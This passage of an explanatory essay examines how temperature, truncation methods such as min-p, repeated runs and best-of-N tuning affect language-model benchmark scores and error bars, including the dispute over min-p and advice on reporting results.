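Other sources of variation may also remain at temperature 0. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) repeated each of their main tests 30 times. They say that widely used evaluation software, such as HELM and the LM Evaluation Harness, standardises test procedures but treats an evaluation as a single run. In their tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents, the best of several reasoning strategies beat the next best in only 77% of paired runs, so someone who ran each strategy once would have a 23% chance of not seeing the better one win.

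A reasoning strategy is a procedure that calls a model repeatedly, for example to explore several partial solutions and continue with the most promising. Potatmitis and colleagues tested how much of the variation in scores came from sampling by running three strategies with GPT-4.1 Nano at temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 on a number puzzle, college science problems and sonnet writing. The middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at T = 0 as at T = 0.7, and in several cases a wider one. Two of the nine combinations of strategy and task were uninformative because their scores never varied.

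Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that token sampling alone doesn't explain the variation. They suggest batching, other features of the provider's servers and randomness in the strategies themselves as possible causes, but they didn't test these.

The result doesn't mean that a single answer from GPT-4.1 Nano varies as much at T = 0 as at T = 0.7. A strategy that chooses at random which partial solutions to continue still does so when the model decodes greedily. Strategies also build later prompts from earlier answers, so one changed token early on can affect everything that follows. To separate these causes, researchers would have to fix the strategies' random choices and run an open-weight model with software whose output doesn't depend on batch size.

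The size of the variation also depends on whether we look at individual questions or at average scores. Across all their tests, Potamitis and colleagues attribute only about 1% of the variance in scores on individual questions to some runs being better overall than others. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after they accounted for the task, the system, the question and the number of tokens. This unexplained variance includes questions that a system gets right in one run and wrong in the next, and these changes partly cancel out in an average.

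### Error bars

Some evaluators may be tempted to lower the temperature to get smaller error bars. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions that the evaluator could have asked. The average score then depends on luck in two ways, through the choice of questions and through the random draws when the model answers them. For answers that are either right or wrong, the variance of the average score is

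Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K) / n

Here x is the success rate on a question, n is the number of questions and K is the number of samples per question. Var(x) measures how much the success rates differ between questions, and E[x(1 − x)] is the average variance of a single answer. Taking more samples per question reduces only the second term.

Miller considers a test of true/false questions that the model answers with one token. At T = 1, its success rates x are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions, Var(x), is then 1/12, and the variance due to random draws, E[x(1 − x)], is 1/6, so the total with one sample per question is 1/4. Greedy decoding turns every success rate above one half into 1 and the rest into 0. This removes the variance due to random draws but pushes the success rates as far apart as possible, which raises Var(x) to 1/4 and leaves the total unchanged.

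| Method | Variance per question | Standard error with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1, one sample | 1/4 | 1.6 points |
| T = 1, two samples | 1/6 | 1.3 points |
| T = 1, four samples | 1/8 | 1.1 points |
| T = 1, very many samples | 1/12 | 0.9 points |
| Greedy decoding, any number of runs | 1/4 | 1.6 points |

In this example, greedy decoding gives the same standard error as one sample at T = 1, and repeating the greedy run doesn't reduce it. To reduce the standard error to 0.9 points with greedy decoding, the evaluator would need 3,000 questions instead of 1,000.

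Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. In Miller's other example, the questions' success rates are spread evenly from one third to 1. The average is 67% at T = 1 but 75% under greedy decoding. The variance per question is 0.22 with one sample at T = 1 and 0.19 with greedy decoding, so greedy decoding makes the error bar slightly smaller but changes the average being estimated. Taking two samples per question at T = 1 would reduce the variance to 0.13 without changing what the test measures.

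Miller recommends taking several samples per question or, for one-token answers, reading the probability of the right token directly from the network. Reading the probability removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't work for answers with written reasoning. He accepts a lower temperature if the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature, as a company might if its product uses greedy decoding.

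His argument also assumes that the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about questions outside the test. Suppose a company has a fixed set of 1,000 forms to process and wants to know how many a model handles correctly. Luck then plays no part in which forms are tested, and greedy decoding leaves only a small uncertainty due to rounding. The company would still learn only how the model does under greedy decoding.

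How much repetition helps in practice depends on how many questions a model gets right only some of the time. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. They set the temperature to 0.3 where they could. On average, a model either solved a problem in all five runs or failed in all five about 80% of the time. Unlimited repetition would narrow the error bar by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that varied most, compared with 42% in Miller's example with evenly spread success rates.

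The low temperature may be part of the reason. Zhou and colleagues note that variation between runs approaches zero as the temperature does, so repeating runs might help more at T = 1. They also mention that many of the problems were either very easy or very hard for the models, which leaves less variation to average out.

In their study, the limited number of problems caused more uncertainty than sampling did. With appropriate error bars, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore usually add problems before adding runs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repeating runs becomes worthwhile when a new, checked problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a generated answer, and that five runs per problem are best when it costs about 88 times as much. They still recommend starting with two or three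 runs, because an evaluator can't tell from a single run how much of the variance comes from sampling.

### The same setting for different models

Evaluators can't always use the same temperature for every model, even when doing so seems fair. Zhou and colleagues wanted to use a temperature of 0.3, a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 4,096 tokens for all 16 models. Because of Anthropic's restrictions, the Claude models received the temperature but not the top-p. OpenAI's o4-mini accepted neither, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a limit of 16,384 tokens. They listed these exceptions and left two of the models out of their summary figures on variance. If they had reported only the intended settings, the test would have seemed more uniform than it was.

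Larni and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only open-weight models, but they used the same temperature for every model, which conflicts with some developers' advice. They ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at T = 0, although DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7 for that model. They also used greedy decoding for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning, which Alibaba had warned against for the earlier Qwen3.

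This could affect one of their main findings, that reasoning sometimes hurts. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes was 95.2% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. Larni and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning interferes with a task the model can already do. Greedy decoding may also have contributed by always following the same faulty line of reasoning. Endless repetition is an unlikely cause, since every response contained a valid answer. With no worked examples, reasoning raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%, so greedy decoding doesn't always put the reasoning mode at a disadvantage. Repeating the comparison at a temperature suited to reasoning would show whether the finding depends on T = 0.

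The models in SyntaxBench also ran on three different software systems and stored their parameters at different levels of precision. Larni and colleagues acknowledge that the software may have caused small differences. Using the same temperature for every model therefore kept one part of the procedure constant while others varied.

An advantage of greedy decoding (T = 0) over other common settings is that it does not depend on the scale of a network's logits. Doubling the logits changes the effect of T = 0.7 but not the top-ranked token. Greedy decoding can still suit some networks much better than others. Reasoning models, for example, can get stuck in loops at T = 0.

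No single temperature works for every model. A value of 0.6 would suit DeepSeek-R1 but exclude Claude Opus 4.7, which accepts only 1.0.

Evaluators can instead adopt a rule of testing each model at the settings its developer recommends, or at the defaults if there are no recommendations. If they announce the rule in advance, it prevents them from searching for a favourable temperature, just as using the same temperature for every model would. The test is also closer to what most users get, since many never change the settings. A developer could choose its recommended settings to do well on benchmarks, but this would be misleading only if its products used different ones.

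Developers' defaults are less suitable for finding out why one model does better than another. If one model scores two points more at T = 0.6 than another does at T = 1, the difference may come from the networks, the temperatures or both. This may not matter to a buyer choosing between the two products, but a researcher who wants to know what further training did to a network has a good reason to use the same decoding procedure before and after. Even then, the same settings can affect the two versions differently, as the shared top-p may have done in Yue and colleagues' comparison.

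## Should evaluators tune the settings or report results across them?

A model tested at one fixed setting can score well below its best. This matters most when testing whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Suppose a laboratory plans to add safeguards if a model completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and the model completes 15% at T = 0 but 24% at T = 0.8. An evaluator who tests only at T = 0 will place the model below the limit, even though anyone who can raise the temperature to 0.8 can push it above.

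Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how high the model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Evaluators therefore have to consider every setting available in that deployment. They also have to consider how many attempts someone misusing the model could make and check, since the best temperature for a hundred attempts is often higher than for one.

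Trying many settings doesn't by itself produce an upper bound on a model's score. If the best result across ten temperatures is 24%, the model can probably reach about 24%, but some untested combination of temperature and top-p may do better. For single-token answers, the ranking of the logits limits what any temperature can achieve. Long answers have no such simple limit, so evaluators need to add a safety margin to the best score they find.

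### The bias of picking the best result

Publishing the best of several scores also overstates a model's success rate, as the earlier example with ten temperatures showed, and with few questions the error can be much larger. Suppose the true rate is 60% at every temperature, and an evaluator runs the model once at each of ten temperatures, with 100 new questions each time. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true rate, so the evaluator will typically report about 67.5%. The bias grows with the number of settings and shrinks with the number of questions:

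| Settings tried | Average best score with 100 questions | Average best score with 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 60.9% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 63.9% |

Evaluators normally use the same questions at every setting, which reduces the bias. An easy set then raises all ten scores together, so they differ only because of the random sampling of answers. If the model's success rate is 0.9 on some questions and 0.1 on the rest, again averaging 60%, the best of ten runs on the same 100 questions averages 64.6%.

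The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of questions and measure the score on another. With 200 questions, the evaluator can try all ten temperatures on one half, run only the best one on the other half, and report only that score. If temperature makes no difference, the reported score will average 60%, because luck on the tuning questions doesn't carry over.

Rerunning the winning temperature on the same questions is a weaker remedy than testing it on separate ones. A rerun removes the luck of the random draws, but a temperature can also suit a particular set of questions by accident, since it raises the success rate on some and lowers it on others. Using separate questions for tuning leaves fewer for the test, and halving the number widens the margin of error by about 41%. The evaluator can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the halves and averaging the two results, but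 if the halves favour different temperatures, the average describes the tuning procedure rather than any one setting.

In a test of dangerous capabilities, an unbiased score with a stated safety margin is easier to interpret than a score that is too high. The high score errs on the side of caution, but by an amount that depends on how many settings and questions the evaluator happened to use.

The bias also distorts comparisons when evaluators tune one method more than another. With 100 new questions for each run, as in the table, a method tried at ten settings will score 4.7 points higher on average than an equally good one tried at two. A fair comparison therefore needs equal tuning effort as well as separate test questions.

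### The dispute over min-p sampling

Unequal tuning is one of the main issues in a dispute over a truncation method called min-p. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed a cut-off that depends on the most probable token:

cut-off = p_base × p_max

Here p_max is the top token's probability, and p_base is a number the user chooses, usually 0.05 or 0.1. The software removes every token below the cut-off and rescales the rest. If the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.07, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, a p_base of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 0.08 and keeps only the top token, whereas a top-p of 0.9 keeps three. If the top token had a probability of 0.10, the cut-off would fall to 0.01 and many more tokens could be kept.

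Min-p should help most at high temperatures. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model is given an unfinished sentence about rainbows whose next word should be "light". It gives "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but only 34.4% at T = 3. At the higher temperature, top-p keeps so many alternatives that the probability of "light" rises only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

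Nguyen and colleagues claimed "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures" and stories that people found better and more varied. The table shows their results, in percent, for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the arithmetic test, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

| Temperature | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
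| 0 (greedy) | 39.4 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 29.2 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 28.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 26.3 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 24.6 |

At T = 1.5, min-p is far ahead on arithmetic, but its score of 18.4% is less than half of greedy decoding's. Random guessing would score 25% on GPQA, so min-p's results there at T = 2 and above show only that the model still gave valid answers and are not evidence of scientific knowledge.

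The gap also depends on how strictly each method truncates. In the main comparison, a top-p of 0.9 scored 0% on arithmetic at T = 2. In another of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a top-p of 0.5 combined with a top-k of 10 scored 30.4% at that temperature. Min-p also improved with stricter truncation, reaching 41.6% with a p_base of 0.6.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, repeated the arithmetic test with equal tuning. They ran 18 models from four families at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with plain sampling, top-k, top-p and min-p. They tried six cut-off values for each truncation method and averaged every score over three random seeds. To give each method the same number of chances to score well by luck, they picked N settings at random for each one and kept its highest score. They repeated this 150 times for each N from 1 to 100 and averaged the results.

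Min-p showed no general advantage. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the test used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the standard format, the results were nearly the same, except that min-p did better for two of Google's Gemma 2 models.

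This procedure leaves a similar bias in each method's score, so it is better for comparing methods than for measuring how well any model does. Trying the same number of settings for each method also doesn't guarantee equal tuning, because someone still has to choose the range. Schaeffer and colleagues tried no p_base above 0.3 and no top-p below 0.7, which excludes the stricter values that worked well at T = 2. They also used only one benchmark, and they say more research is needed to establish whether all these methods perform alike after equal tuning.

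Their criticism of the writing test shows how unequal tuning can affect a comparison. GPT-4 Turbo judged texts from each method against texts from plain sampling at T = 1, so a score of 50% means the two were equally good. Nguyen and colleagues had tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling. The best score was 56.5%, for min-p with a p_base of 0.1 at T = 1.5. The same setting with a different random seed scored 52.9%. Scores typically drop like this when the best of many results is repeated, but one rerun can't show how much of the original score was luck, since each figure has a margin of error of 3.7 points.

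Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p at T = 1 but the lower of two for top-p. The current version reports top-p's higher score, 50.4%, compared with 52.0% for min-p. The difference is well within the margin of error.

In the original human study, participants rated the quality and diversity of stories on a scale from 1 to 10. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the paper had left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. They ran twelve comparisons of min-p with plain sampling and top-p, using the settings meant to produce varied stories. Min-p was significantly better in five at the usual threshold of 0.05, but in only one after they tightened the threshold to account for the twelve tests. Nguyen and colleagues had reached a conclusion more favourable to min-p by pooling all the ratings, including those for a top-p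 of 0.1, which allows hardly any variation.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues revised their paper. They added the missing ratings, withdrew a claim about how many software projects use min-p, and defended comparisons at fixed temperatures, arguing that users typically pick one temperature. They also ran a second human study with different software. The first study's software had truncated before applying the temperature, which weakens the effect of truncation. In the new study, at T = 3, stories generated with min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 for quality, while those generated with top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2. At T = 1, the scores were 7.6 and 6.7. In the revised paper, they concede that min-p's quality at high temperatures may be lower than low temperatures can achieve.

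The score for plain sampling also fell, from 6.8 to 1.0 at T = 3. The order of truncation and temperature can't explain this, because plain sampling doesn't truncate. The first study's software, Hugging Face Transformers, has long applied top-k sampling with k = 50 by default, so the "plain" stories may have been truncated without anyone noticing. The new study also told participants to mark down incoherent stories, which could explain part of the drop.

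A disputed diversity score affects whether high temperatures have any advantage. The revised paper gives min-p at 0.05 a diversity score of 7.8 at T = 2, the highest in the new study, and a quality score of 6.0. A writer might accept somewhat worse stories for that much more variety. But Schaeffer and colleagues calculate from the published ratings that the diversity score should be 5.8, lower than plain sampling's scores at T = 1.

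The evidence therefore supports only the claim that min-p makes high temperatures less destructive, not that it gives better results than other methods when each uses its best settings. Temperature also still matters with min-p. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues criticise top-k, top-p and min-p for extreme sensitivity to temperature, though they are promoting a rival method. For min-p, the sensitivity follows from the formula. If the software applies the temperature first, a token survives when its logit is within T × ln(1/p_base) of the highest. With a p_base of 0.1, this admits tokens up to 10 times less likely than the top one at T = 1. Raising T to 3 admits tokens that were up to 1,000 times less likely at T = 1.

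### Mapping success against temperature

Nguyen and colleagues mostly compared methods at the same temperature, while Schaeffer and colleagues compared the best scores each method could reach. Each comparison uses only some of the success rates across combinations of temperature and truncation. If evaluators reported more of those rates, readers could make either comparison themselves.

Voudouris and colleagues recommend something similar for capabilities in general. They want evaluators to map how the probability of success changes as a condition varies, such as the number of steps in their arithmetic test. Evaluators can then compare two systems across the whole range or by the point where each system's probability of success falls below some threshold. Voudouris and colleagues criticise the usual search for a model's worst behaviour because it covers only a tiny, deliberately selected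 part of the possible conditions.

Their examples of conditions are mostly features of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, and don't include temperature. But an evaluator can extend the method by varying temperature along with difficulty. Take the network from the earlier example that gives the right token a probability of 0.98 at each step when T = 1, and fails if it makes a single mistake:

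| Temperature | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | Most steps with success above one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 99.2% | 97.9% | 1,664 |
| 1.0 | 90.4% | 66.8% | 36.4% | 34 |
| 2.0 | 51.3% | 6.9% | 0.1% | 5 |

Changing the temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 1 makes a difference of more than 60 points on the 50-step problems, but an evaluator who used only five-step problems might conclude that the change hardly matters.

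A table like this is also useful to people who disagree about whether temperature is part of the system that has the capability or only a test condition. The first group can read each row as the profile of a different system, while the second can read the whole table as the profile of one network. They would agree on every number, and both need information that a single score at T = 1 would leave out.

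Temperature, unlike the difficulty of a problem, is often the user's choice, so a failure at T = 2 means little if nobody has a reason to use that setting. Evaluators should therefore cover the range of temperatures that people use or might use, including people who might misuse the model if the test concerns safety.

### What a report could look like

For an ordinary benchmark, testing a few temperatures is enough to show roughly how scores change with temperature. The following are invented results for a test of 200 questions. The last column gives the lowest and highest scores from ten runs of the full test.

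| Temperature | Samples per question | Average success rate | pass@10 | Range of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 62.0% | not measured | not measured |
| 0.6 | 10 | 63.1% | 87.5% | 59.5–66.5% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 61.3% | 91.0% | 57.0–65.5% |
| 1.3 | 10 | 41.6% | 87.5% | 37.0–46.5% |

The evaluators would state above the table the exact model version, the date, the prompt, the top-p and top-k values, the limit on answer length, and the software or service they used. They would also say whether they chose the temperatures in advance and whether the service applied them.

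These results show several things that a single score would hide. The model works about equally well from T = 0 to T = 1 but much worse at 1.3. But someone who can check ten answers loses little at 1.3, because pass@10 is still 87.5%. The ranges show that one run at T = 0.6 could have scored anything from about 60% to 66%. The table doesn't establish that 0.6 is the best temperature for a single attempt, since its 1.8-point lead over T = 1 could be due to chance. An evaluator who wants to advertise 63.1% as the model's best score would need to confirm it on other questions.

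The main drawback is the amount of computation. This table requires 6,200 answers, compared with 200 for one greedy run. If a reasoning model writes 10,000 tokens per answer, that is 62 million tokens instead of 2 million. Testing three values of top-p and three levels of reasoning effort at each of the four temperatures would produce 36 combinations and, with ten samples per question, require 72,000 answers.

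Evaluators can save money by testing the most important setting on all the questions and the others on a random subset. Ten samples for each of 200 questions at T = 1, plus the other three temperatures on 50 questions, would take 3,050 answers. The smaller sample would still reveal a drop of 20 points, but not a difference of two. If the results barely change across the subset, there is little reason to pay to test every setting on every question.

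### Different policies for different questions

The right policy depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Policy |
|---|---|
| How well will a product work for its users? | Use the product's own settings |
| Did further training improve a network? | Use the same settings before and after, preferably more than one |
| Which model is better for someone willing to adjust the settings? | Tune each model with equal effort, then test on separate questions |
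| How much harm could someone do with a model? | Search the settings available to that person, allow for repeated attempts and add a safety margin |
| Does a finding depend on the settings? | Report results across a range chosen in advance |

One set of results can serve more than one purpose. In the hacking example, the 15% at T = 0 applies to a product that decodes greedily, and the 24% at T = 0.8 is a starting point for assessing what someone who has the model's parameters could do.

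Public leaderboards are harder to fit into this scheme because their readers have different questions. A leaderboard that can show only one score per model could use the developer's recommended settings and link to results at other temperatures. If it published each model's best score instead, a model could move up the ranking just because someone tried more settings for it.
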